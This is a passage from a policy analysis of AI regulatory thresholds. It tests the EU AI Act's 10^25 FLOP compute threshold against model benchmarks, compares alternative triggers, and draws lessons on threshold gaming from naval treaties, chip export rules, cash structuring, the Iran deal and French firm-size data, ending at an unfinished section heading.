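| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | −0.33 | Rightly exempt |
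| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 | False negative |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | −0.45 | Rightly exempt |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 18 trillion | 8.2 × 10^23 | −0.17 | Rightly exempt |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | −1.80 | Rightly exempt |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | −0.93 | Rightly exempt |
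| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 4.3 × 10^23 | −1.93 | Rightly exempt |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | −3.96 | Rightly exempt |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | −1.75 | Rightly exempt |

The threshold classifies nine models correctly, but all nine are easy cases. It misses both models it should flag, and the only model it does flag scores below the borderline.

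Twelve models are a very small sample, and it is skewed because the developers of most large models don't publish these figures. We can roughly correct for this using the full list of 33. Nine models on it, including GPT-4o, score at least as high as GPT-4o, and seven of those are closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If all seven took more than 10^25 operations, the threshold misses two of the nine, or 22%. If one of the smaller ones, such as o1-mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash, took less, the threshold misses more. With only nine cases, a 22% miss rate is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 60%.

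The scores are rough too. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures, and some results are plainly wrong. Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023, gets 73% in competition mathematics and 8% in general knowledge. That mistake doesn't affect the verdict on Llama 2 7B, but the verdict on Qwen2.5 72B is fragile. Qwen's score would fall below the borderline if the model got seven fewer of the science benchmark's 198 questions right, a drop of 3.5 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 would have to drop about 25 points.

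The error count also depends partly on which model is used as the borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that by July 2025 a more capable model, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, would have been more realistic. If the borderline were o1-preview, which scored 2.79, neither Qwen2.5 72B nor DeepSeek-V3 would be a false negative. The right choice depends on how exclusive a group "the most advanced models" is, which the Act doesn't settle.

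Even so, the table shows that compute and capability mostly rise together across all twelve models, but not among the five that took more than 3 × 10^24 operations. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and about 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.84 for all twelve and slightly negative for those five. Five models are too few to prove much, but the difference makes sense. Compute varies about 450-fold across the whole table, which is enough to outweigh differences in data and technique. Among the top five it varies only about twelvefold, so a better method can easily matter more than extra compute. A threshold has to distinguish between models close to it, so a strong correlation over a wide range is weak evidence that it works.

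### DeepSeek-V3 in detail

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The model's training compute is a third of the EU's threshold. A regulator should rule out a mistake in the compute figure or the capability score before calling the model a false negative.

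The estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations looks sound. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. To perform that many operations in that time, the chips would have run at about 35% of peak speed, which is ordinary. The true total would have to be three times the estimate to cross the threshold, a much larger error than the 30% that the European Commission allows.

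The capability score is also easy to check. DeepSeek-V3 scored 76.3% in general knowledge, 55.1% in science, 66.2% in mathematics and 88.4% in programming. The formula gives 1.98 + 1.80 + 1.52 + 1.75 − 5.25, or about 1.8. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o by 11 points in science and almost 19 in mathematics, and was slightly behind it in programming.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built by training V3 further, and reported results close to those of o1 in mathematics and programming. Even if the later training made up 20% of R1's total compute, as one estimate suggests, the total is only about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's threshold would therefore have exempted both V3 and R1, one of the leading reasoning models of its time.

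*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025, one from each of eight companies and not selected by compute. They include R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B (whose base model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (about 6.3 × 10^24), so at least three of the eight were probably below 10^25. This is weaker evidence than a test score, because a list with one model per company may include some that are only their makers' best, but it also suggests that a 10^25 threshold would miss some frontier models.

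Later models repeat the pattern. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. It scores 134.9 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about nine points more than GPT-4, which took roughly seven times as much compute to train. The nearest counterpart from 2026 may be GLM-5, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released in February. Its reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens imply 6.8 × 10^24 operations, not counting any later reinforcement learning, which could bring the total closer to the threshold.

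Whether such models count as false negatives again depends on where the regulator draws the line. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the most capable models by three months on average. A regulator could reasonably ignore them if it wanted to cover only the single best model, but not if it worried about abilities that were new and barely understood three months earlier.

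Outsiders can't repeat the check on the leading closed models of 2026, because there are no public estimates of their training compute. The Commission's AI Office could, since it can now demand the figures from developers. It could publish the error count without naming any model, and it should, because nobody else can tell how well the threshold works today.

### Hooker's objection and the filter reply

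Sara Hooker's 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute and risk are only loosely linked and that the link keeps changing. Better data, further training and access to tools can improve a model with little extra training compute. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger open model from 2023. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute.

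The twelve-model table supports her argument more strongly for models near the threshold than over the whole range. It can't test the other half of her argument, about the step from capability to harm.

In a report that the governor of California requested in September 2024, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute "should not be used alone". They accept its practical advantages, but their doubts are mostly about what it leaves out. The amount of compute a model needs varies widely with the kind of content it handles, such as text or video, and doesn't show how a developer releases the model or how many people come to rely on it. They add that if regulators use compute at all, it may work best as an initial filter.

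Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter, which they argue can flag many harmless models as long as it misses few dangerous ones.

This is a good defence of filters in general but a poor one of 10^25, because false negatives are the errors that a filter can least afford. Here is how the twelve models would fare under other thresholds:

| Compute threshold | Models covered | Real cases caught | False positives | False negatives |
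|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 × 10^24 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10^24 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 10^23 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 0 |

A threshold of 3 × 10^24 catches both real cases but adds two false positives. Because it was chosen with the results already known, a regulator would have to test it on other models before relying on it. Still, accepting more false positives to miss fewer real cases is the right change for a filter.

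Whether the extra false positives matter depends on what is required of those models. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that no benchmark in a regulator's set should cost more than about $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days. At those limits, running their full set of six would cost $6,000 and take 18 working days for each model. Testing 100 extra models would cost $600,000 and take about eight years of staff time, which the industry as a whole could afford. Applying the Act's full duties to 100 extra models would be a much heavier burden. The filter reply therefore supports a lower threshold that triggers a cheap test, while the EU has a higher threshold that triggers heavy duties.

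### Other triggers

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a trigger that matches the purpose of the rule, and then checking when the quantity becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. On accuracy, cost and timing, the main candidates compare like this:

| Trigger | Likely errors | Cost of measuring | When known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Misses efficient models, catches large but mediocre ones | Very low | Before training |
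| Capability tests | Miss models that testers run badly, and specialised dangers | Up to about $1,000 and three days per benchmark | After training |
| Number of users | Misses powerful models with few users | Low for companies that host the model | After release |
| Company revenue or spending | Misses small developers, may catch large firms that barely develop AI | Very low | Before training |

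Brundage and colleagues observe that lawmakers tend to prefer compute, revenue and spending to direct measures of capability because these proxies are simpler and more predictable, reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

### Capability tests

Capability tests come closest to the wording of the AI Act, and they flag DeepSeek-V3. To keep the cost down, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose running them in stages. A model that scores below 65% in general knowledge is excluded. The rest take the science and mathematics tests, with pass marks of 40% and 45%, and only the models that remain take the more expensive tests, which require completing programming tasks independently.

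In Hobbhahn and colleagues' data, the general knowledge test alone eliminates 19 of the 33 models and none of the nine that score at least as high as GPT-4o, which is impressive for one cheap test. But the 19 include DeepSeek-R1, which repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering and scored −2.66, third from the bottom. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that this result is wrong. A regulator that relied on the test would have exempted R1, as the compute threshold does, though for a different reason.

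The details of the rule need as much care as those for counting compute. The proposal exempts a model that scores below 40% and 45% "respectively" in science and mathematics, but it isn't clear whether the model must fall below both thresholds or just one. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% in science and 45.2% in mathematics, so it would be exempt only if one is enough.

Benchmarks also stop separating the top models once they all approach full marks. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in 2025 that this had already happened to the programming benchmark in their formula. They recommend reviewing the benchmarks and the borderline every six months, which would not have been too often. They proposed using part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, to test programming skills. By February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create SWE-bench Verified, said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability,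 as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

Capability tests also come too late to trigger any duties during training. But once a model is available, outsiders can run the tests themselves, while they can't check a training run. Bommasani and colleagues stress the value of outside checks, citing an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether they were covered. Widespread "null compliance" followed, in which companies published nothing and outsiders couldn't tell whether the rule applied to those companies.

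General tests may still miss specific dangers. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, points out that a model with mediocre general scores could still be good at helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Vanschoren, who also worked on the capability score, proposes a double trigger that adds tests for specific harms. To limit the burden, the demanding tests would apply only to models that cross a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses.

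The supply of such tests is uneven. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations but warns that many cover very narrow questions, and that some use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests of cyber skills are fairly mature, but tests of harmful manipulation are at an early stage, so for now a double trigger would work better for some dangers than for others. The condition about high-risk uses is important because a first stage based only on capability would exempt the specialised models that Vanschoren is worried about.

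### Counting users

The AI Act already allows the Commission to consider how widely people use a model. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, works out how a regulator could count users in general.

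Each company that offers a model would report every month how many people had sent the model more than a set number of requests. It would count registered accounts where possible and internet addresses otherwise. The regulator would add up the reports for each model. Under the study's proposal, the duty to report would probably start at thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and a model's reach would count towards systemic risk only once it had millions of users.

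The difficult cases involve companies that build products on someone else's model. Suppose a start-up pays for access to a model and uses it to run a chatbot for 500,000 people. The model's developer sees only one customer. Under the proposal, the start-up would also report its users, so the total would be 500,001, an overcount of one that does no harm.

Public data can't replace these reports. Downloads and social media mentions show that a model is popular, but not how many people in the EU used it last month. Surveys can't either, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. Since nobody has the figures yet, the study recommends collecting reports for several months before choosing a threshold. That is sensible advice for any new proxy. Neither the EU nor the United States had comparable data when it chose a compute threshold.

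Reach is mainly a proxy for harms that a model can cause even if it is nowhere near the frontier. The study focuses on biases that do little harm in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions. According to the study, these harms are less severe than the catastrophes people fear from highly capable models, but they are almost certainly happening already.

A user count is a poor trigger for obligations aimed at dangerous capabilities. A powerful model that a company uses only internally has no outside users, but Brundage and colleagues note that it can still cause harm. The count also comes too late for open-weight models. DeepSeek's chatbot drew huge numbers of users in late January 2025, a month after the company released V3 for anyone to download. By the time a regulator received a monthly user count, people would already have had copies that no regulator could recall.

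### Company size

Revenue and spending are the easiest quantities to check, because most large companies already have audited accounts. Brundage and colleagues also make a good case for looking at the company as well as the model. They argue that risk arises from the combination of a company's AI systems, its hardware and the way it makes decisions, so tests of a single model can miss much of it.

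That is a reason to direct some duties at companies, but it doesn't make size a good way to choose the companies. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size, and their main example of a small developer with an influential model is DeepSeek. They add that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as the number of employees, while a huge company in another industry could be covered by the rules because it is experimenting with AI.

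DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. That is about one-eighteenth of the $100 million threshold in California's vetoed bill, so a similar test based on the cost of the training run would have missed the model. A test based on all of a company's spending on AI research would come closer to catching it, since it would include failed experiments and staff. But companies could disagree about what counts as AI research, and the test would lose the simplicity that makes a threshold based on training cost attractive.

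California and New York impose their fuller duties only on developers that exceed both a company threshold and a compute threshold. Requiring both makes false negatives more likely, because the rule misses every model that either test alone would miss. That may be acceptable if the purpose is to spare small companies. A law meant to catch more of the dangerous models should instead cover developers that exceed either threshold, although it would also cover more harmless models.

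## Finding and closing the ways parties game a threshold

A threshold can pick out the right cases when it takes effect and stop doing so once people adjust to it. Much of this adjustment is legal, such as redesigning a product to fit under a published limit. If the new product is as worrying as the old one, the drafters have to change the rule. If a company instead breaks the rule by understating a figure, the remedy is better inspection. Parties sometimes do both at once, so a regulator has to work out which problems it faces.

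Most gaming follows one of four patterns.

| Pattern | Documented case | How it showed | Rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building up to the line | Cruisers under the 1922 naval treaty | New cruisers clustered at the maximum size | Caps on each navy's total cruiser tonnage |
| Improving what is not counted | Nvidia's chips for China, 2022–23 | New chips matched restricted ones except in one respect | New performance metrics |
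| Splitting | Cash transactions at American banks | Repeated sums just under $10,000 | Adding up related transactions, and a criminal offence |
| Seeking exemptions | Iran's nuclear stocks under the 2015 deal | Stocks at the limit, and private decisions about what to count | Publication of the decisions |

### Building up to the line

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total battleship tonnage of five navies. It limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster type of warship, to 10,000 tons and guns of 8 inches in calibre, but it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes. The negotiators agreed on the cruiser limits with little debate, partly because Britain wanted to keep some large cruisers it was already building.

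A navy that may build any number of ships, each up to a fixed size, has little reason to build small ones. GlobalSecurity's *Treaty Cruiser* describes the limit as both an upper and a lower bound on later designs, and says that a race to build cruisers replaced the race to build battleships. The treaty wasn't the only cause, since the US Navy had already decided that smaller cruisers weren't worth building for the distances of the Pacific. But the limit gave every navy the same target, and none wanted its cruisers to be weaker than a rival's.

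Designers also made use of the counting rule. The treaty measured "standard displacement", which excluded fuel and reserve boiler water. British designers protected two new battleships against torpedoes with layers of water that the boilers could also use, so under the rules its weight didn't count.

Italy went further and understated the size of its ships. According to Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*, the ship had a standard displacement of 11,683 tons, 17% over the limit. The treaty gave nobody a right to inspect, and the British learned of the excess only because the ship put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, a few months before the treaty expired. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so one dry-dock inspection to measure the hull below the waterline would have exposed the false figure years earlier.

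The London Naval Treaty of 1930 answered the race in cruisers by capping total tonnage. It also divided cruisers into heavy and light, with the line at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the allowances:

| Navy | Heavy cruisers | Light cruisers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 tons | 143,500 tons |
| Britain | 146,800 tons | 192,200 tons |
| Japan | 108,400 tons | 100,450 tons |

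A navy that built every ship at 10,000 tons now used up its allowance sooner. The United States could have at most 18 heavy cruisers of that size. Britain, which needed many ships to patrol its empire, had a reason to build smaller ones again.

The new treaty also closed a gap in the definition of an aircraft carrier. The 1922 text covered only carriers above 10,000 tons, and Japan had designed the *Ryūjō* to fall below that limit. But the new 6.1-inch gun limit for light cruisers could be gamed too. Japan armed its *Mogami* class with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, counted the ships as light cruisers, and replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after leaving the treaty system. Drafters who close one gap should expect parties to study the new threshold just as closely.

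### Improving what is not counted

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and it performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

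The drafters had evidently fitted the limits to the A100. Nvidia then designed chips to fit the limits.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Covered by 2022 rule | Covered by 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

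Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay under an American export limit. They were the A100 and H100 with slower links. The rule covered only chips that met its conditions on both processing speed and link speed, so Nvidia could leave the processing speed alone. Slower links are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, but good engineering can reduce it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and the model also fell below the EU's compute threshold.

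The department replaced the test in October 2023, dropping link speed and making a score of 4,800 enough by itself. It also added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that a buyer couldn't escape the rule by buying many small, efficient chips. A chip could fall under the rule at a score of 2,400 if its density was at least 1.6, or at 1,600 if its density was at least 3.2.

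Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, which is 1.3% below 2,400, and had a density of about 2.9. Its processing score was only 15% of the H100's, but its link to other chips was as fast and its memory was faster, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. Memory speed, which the rule didn't count, often matters more than arithmetic when a finished model answers users' questions. The H20 was therefore good for running models, though weak for training them.

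In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speed. The administration then loosened its policy, agreeing in August 2025 to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. A January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review to chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's score. The rule set conditions, such as independent testing and a cap on shipments relative to American sales. The department has revised its chip rules every year since 2022, so an exporter should check the regulations for current figures.

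The government made the 2026 change because it had decided to allow sales that it used to forbid, not because of gaming. The changes of 2023 and April 2025 did respond to gaming, and each came after Nvidia had put a new product on the market. Regulators could find some of these gaps earlier by asking a few engineers, before a limit is published, to design the best product that stays just under it. If that product would still cause the harm, the limit needs another metric.

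Better metrics would still leave some gaps. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the export rules rely on someone being able to trace chips after sale and stop buyers from combining weaker ones, but provide no means of doing either.

### Splitting an activity into parts

American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. Money launderers responded by sending several people to several branches, each with a smaller sum. The authorities then required banks to add together any cash transactions they know were made by or for the same person on one day. In 1986 Congress also made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, a practice known as structuring.

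The best-known later case of splitting is that of Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives. He was withdrawing $50,000 at a time to pay hush money when his bank asked him about it. According to his 2015 indictment, he then took out $952,000 in at least 106 withdrawals of less than $10,000 each, about $9,000 on average. He pleaded guilty to structuring. A single $9,000 withdrawal is not evidence of splitting, but a hundred of them, starting just after the bank's question, are hard to explain in any other way.

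The US offence of splitting deposits to avoid the reports required above $10,000 has also caught innocent people. Some small shops regularly bank just under $10,000 because that is what they take in cash, or because their insurance covers no more. The US tax authority seized money from businesses based on the pattern of deposits alone, and in 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that most of the owners in the cases it sampled had earned the money legally. Investigators who see a pattern just below a threshold have good reason to ask questions, but they should hear the answers before punishing anyone.

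### Seeking exemptions

A party that has reached a limit can also argue that some of its stock shouldn't count. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries encouraged such arguments because it set many limits and let a joint commission of the parties interpret them.

The negotiators derived the main uranium limits from a "breakout time" of one year. Breakout time is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, the American estimate was two to three months. It depends on how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran runs and how much partly enriched uranium it starts with. The deal therefore limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of an early type for ten years, and to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67% for fifteen years.

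The standard enrichment formulas show how the two limits work together. The figures below are from a rough calculation for one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment. The calculation assumes that each of the 5,060 machines does 0.85 separative work units (the usual measure of enrichment effort) a year and that Iran loses no time rearranging them.

| Starting stock of hexafluoride at 3.67% | Breakout time |
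|---|---|
| None | 15 months |
| 300 kg | 12 months |
| 600 kg | 10 months |
| 1,200 kg | 4 months |

At 300 kg, the breakout time is one year, as the negotiators wanted. The commission can also use the table to judge a request for an exemption, because the table converts kilograms into lost breakout time. Another 100 kg of hexafluoride would shorten breakout by a little under a month.

The limit on heavy water was based instead on Iran's needs, which the deal "estimated" at 130 tonnes until engineers had rebuilt its reactor at Arak and at 90 tonnes afterwards. Heavy water is useful for producing plutonium because it lets a reactor run on natural uranium. The deal required Iran to make any excess available for export. The IAEA measured 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 tonnes that November.

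Western governments treated 130 tonnes of heavy water as a cap. Iran argued that the text gave only an estimate and that it had offered the excess for sale. It then shipped 11 tonnes to Oman to await a buyer, and critics questioned whether Iran had given up stock it still owned. The excess was less than 1% and had almost no military value, because Iran had filled the core of the old reactor with concrete. But a party that twice crosses a line by a trivial amount learns how the others will react. The drafters could have avoided the argument by writing "shall not exceed", saying whether stock held abroad counts, and allowing a fixed period to correct a small excess.

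The argument over exempted uranium was more serious because the commission had met in private. In September 2016 David Albright and Andrea Stricker of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reported, citing unnamed officials, that the commission had agreed not to count some enriched uranium toward the 300 kg limit, including material in waste. The US government denied that anyone had loosened the deal. In December the parties published several of the commission's decisions, under which the uranium in question counted as unrecoverable.

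A month later the commission took the same view of uranium stuck in the pipes of a processing plant. Iran had been close to the limit of 202.8 kg of uranium (the amount in 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride), but shortly afterwards, in February 2017, the IAEA reported a stock of 101.7 kg, about half the limit.

The exemptions look defensible. Uranium that can't be extracted from sludge doesn't shorten breakout time, and wrongly exempting 100 kg of uranium would have cut the one-year breakout time by only five or six weeks. The secrecy did more damage, because outsiders couldn't tell a sensible technical ruling from a favour. A commission that can grant exemptions should publish each decision with the amount, the reason, and the effect on the quantity the limit was derived from. It should also cap the total, because small exemptions can add up.

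### Looking for bunching below a line

Each of these cases left evidence in the figures. When enough parties face the same threshold, a regulator can search for such evidence systematically. People who avoid a threshold tend to stop just short of it, so their cases cluster below the line and leave a gap above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) gives a clear example from France. A firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and take on several other duties. The paper uses tax records covering about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007 and concentrates on some 200,000 manufacturers.

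Such a test starts by estimating how many cases there would be at each size without the threshold. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the number of French firms with n employees was roughly proportional to 1/n^1.8. Without the threshold, there should then be about 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49, because (49/50)^1.8 is about 0.96.

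The next step is to compare this curve with the records, which show a far larger drop at 50 employees. There were too many firms with about 46 to 49 employees and too few with 50 to about 58. Above that range, the recorded curve returned to its normal slope but at a lower level, which suggests that the duties also held back firms well above the threshold. American firms showed no such bulge at 50.

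A regulator then has to rule out innocent explanations, and Garicano and colleagues used several further checks:

- About 12% of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 again the next year. The figure was 4% at 47 employees and 2% at 52.
- Firms just below the line were unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if some of them would otherwise have grown.
- Employees just below the line worked about 1,710 hours a year instead of the expected 1,650, and investment per worker was also higher there. The firms seem to have expanded in ways that the law didn't count, much as Nvidia did.
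- The bulge also appeared among independent firms, so it wasn't only the work of groups that had split themselves into subsidiaries.

They took these as signs that firms really were staying small. They doubted that false reporting could be a major cause, partly because France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) later challenged that reading in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. They found a peak at 49 employees in the firm sizes that employers declare for tax, but not in sizes calculated from social security records of individual workers. They conclude that a large proportion of employers manipulate the declared figure, which carries no substantial penalty and can help a firm escape its duties under labour law.

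Their evidence on the peak is strong, because social security records are much harder to manipulate to suit one threshold. Garicano and colleagues had also noticed that the jump was less clear in such data. The longer hours and extra investment are harder to explain as false reporting, so some firms may have stayed small as well. The dispute affects estimates of the laws' cost, which Garicano and colleagues put at 3.4% of GDP. A summary from the Institut des politiques publiques, *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, urges caution about such estimates because they assume that firms obey the law, and calls for more direct checks on compliance.

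The two explanations call for opposite remedies. If firms really stay at 49, inspecting them more often achieves nothing, and the legislature might soften the step at 50. If they have 55 employees and declare 49, softening the step rewards them for lying. A regulator can tell which is happening by comparing the declared figure with one collected for another purpose. Access to such a figure is worth arranging when the rule is written, because a party that has started to misreport will resist it later.

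### What is known about AI developers

No AI developer is publicly known to have kept a model below a legal compute threshold on purpose. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the compute that would have met the EU's threshold, though it is sometimes treated as a model that escaped the rules. A developer that wanted only to avoid the rules could have used almost three times as much. A shortage of chips and a good training method better explain the model's size.

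The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that no developer has gamed the threshold. The European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, so for most of the AI Act's life developers had limited reason to do so. Gaming would also be hard to detect. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

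Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that developers might avoid a threshold by "compute structuring", which means dividing a training run among several cloud companies. They think new training methods have made this much more feasible but are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, raises distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one, as another possible gap. Harned doubts it would succeed in the EU, because the AI Act lets the Commission classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators as well as by compute.

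Split training runs and distillation need different responses. The EU's threshold applies to the cumulative compute behind a model, wherever the work took place, so splitting a run would hide the total without lawfully reducing it. The Commission could address this under the existing rule if it had better information. Addressing distillation would mean reconsidering the rule itself, because the guidelines don't count the larger model's training, even when a developer reports everything honestly.

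A bunching test would help less here than in France, because few models are close to the threshold. Suppose ten models have reported totals within 30% of 10^25 and that, without gaming, each would be equally likely to fall on either side. Chance alone would put eight or more below the threshold about 5% of the time. The allowance for error also lets a developer whose honest estimates range from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 report the lower one, which would create bunching in the reports without any change in the models.

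With so few cases, the Commission would learn more from examining each one. It could ask why a run stopped at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and check whether the chip-hours agree with the reported total. The developer's planning documents would show whether it had intended a longer run, and a run cut short for a technical reason will usually have left records of the problem.

### Counter-rules

Aggregation directly counters splitting. The drafter decides which parts to count together, for instance everything under common control, done for the same purpose, or done within a set period. The bank rule adds up one person's transactions in one day. The 1974 test-ban treaty's protocol counted explosions within two kilometres and a tenth of a second of each other as one test. Narrower definitions are easier to avoid. The revoked US order's separate threshold for computing clusters covered only machines in a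 single data centre. Harned notes that California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, closed this gap by using the same figures without that condition.

Aggregation should also cover work done in stages. Pistillo and colleagues report that SB 1047 would have applied to a model made by further training a covered model, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Without such a clause, a company could start from another developer's finished model and count only the training it added.

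None of this works unless somebody can see all the parts. A bank can add up one customer's withdrawals, but it doesn't know about the customer's account at another bank. Cloud companies have the same difficulty, although Ansari rates their billing records as already usable for monitoring. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold. The warnings would need to go to a regulator that could combine them.

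An anti-avoidance clause covers arrangements that the drafters didn't foresee. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has one. It forbids a company to divide its services to get around the Act's numeric thresholds, and allows the Commission to designate the company anyway. The AI Act has no equivalent for compute, although the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold partly serves the same purpose.

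Such a clause depends on purpose, which is hard to prove. The cash cases suggest treating ordinary duties and penalties separately. If the parts clearly belong together, the regulator can add them up and apply the ordinary duties without proving motive, but it should need proof of intent before it imposes a penalty.

Adding metrics helps against parties that improve what isn't counted, provided that meeting any one threshold is enough to bring a product under the rule. The 2022 chip rule covered only chips with both a high processing score and a fast link, so a designer could escape it by reducing either. If the rule had covered chips that met either condition, the A800 and H800 would have needed licences because of their scores, and the H20 because of its link.

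Adding metrics also produces more false positives. The 2023 rule covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold mainly to gamers. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower version for China that scored just under 4,800. The regulator also has to measure each extra metric and keep it up to date, so two or three well-chosen ones are probably better than ten.

Tiered duties reduce the incentive to game a threshold. Suppose crossing a threshold costs a developer €10 million, and every 10% of compute beyond it is worth €3 million to the developer. The developer will stay below the threshold unless it wants to exceed it by more than 33%. If crossing the first threshold costs only €2 million and the other duties apply at higher levels of compute, the developer will cross it if it wants to exceed it by more than 7%. Each later threshold creates a small incentive of its own, but fewer developers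 will find it worth redesigning a model to avoid any one of them.

The French figures offer some support. Firms there also took on extra duties at 10 employees, but these were lighter, such as paying social security contributions monthly instead of quarterly. Garicano and colleagues found that the duties at 10 added almost nothing to the cost of each worker, while those at 50 added about 2.3%, and the conspicuous bulge was at 50. The comparison is imperfect because false reporting accounts for at least part of that bulge, but firms also have less reason to misreport their size when the next duty adds little cost.

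Under the AI Act, a developer that crosses 10^25 operations takes on all the systemic-risk duties at once. A cheap test at a lower level, such as 3 × 10^24, would catch more of the capable models. It would also make the increase in duties less abrupt if the full duties depended on the test results. The Commission would already know about a developer just below 10^25, so the developer would gain much less by stopping there.

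## Pairing the number with a power to judge

Aggregation clauses and extra metrics deal with the gaps that drafters can foresee. For other gaps, someone needs the authority to decide that a model, a plant or a state is subject to the rule or in breach of it. The EU's AI Act makes its number a presumption that a developer or the European Commission can challenge. The Chemical Weapons Convention states its ban in words and uses tonnages mainly to direct inspectors. The IAEA started with uniform criteria and later gave its staff more discretion.

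### Arguing a model out of the class

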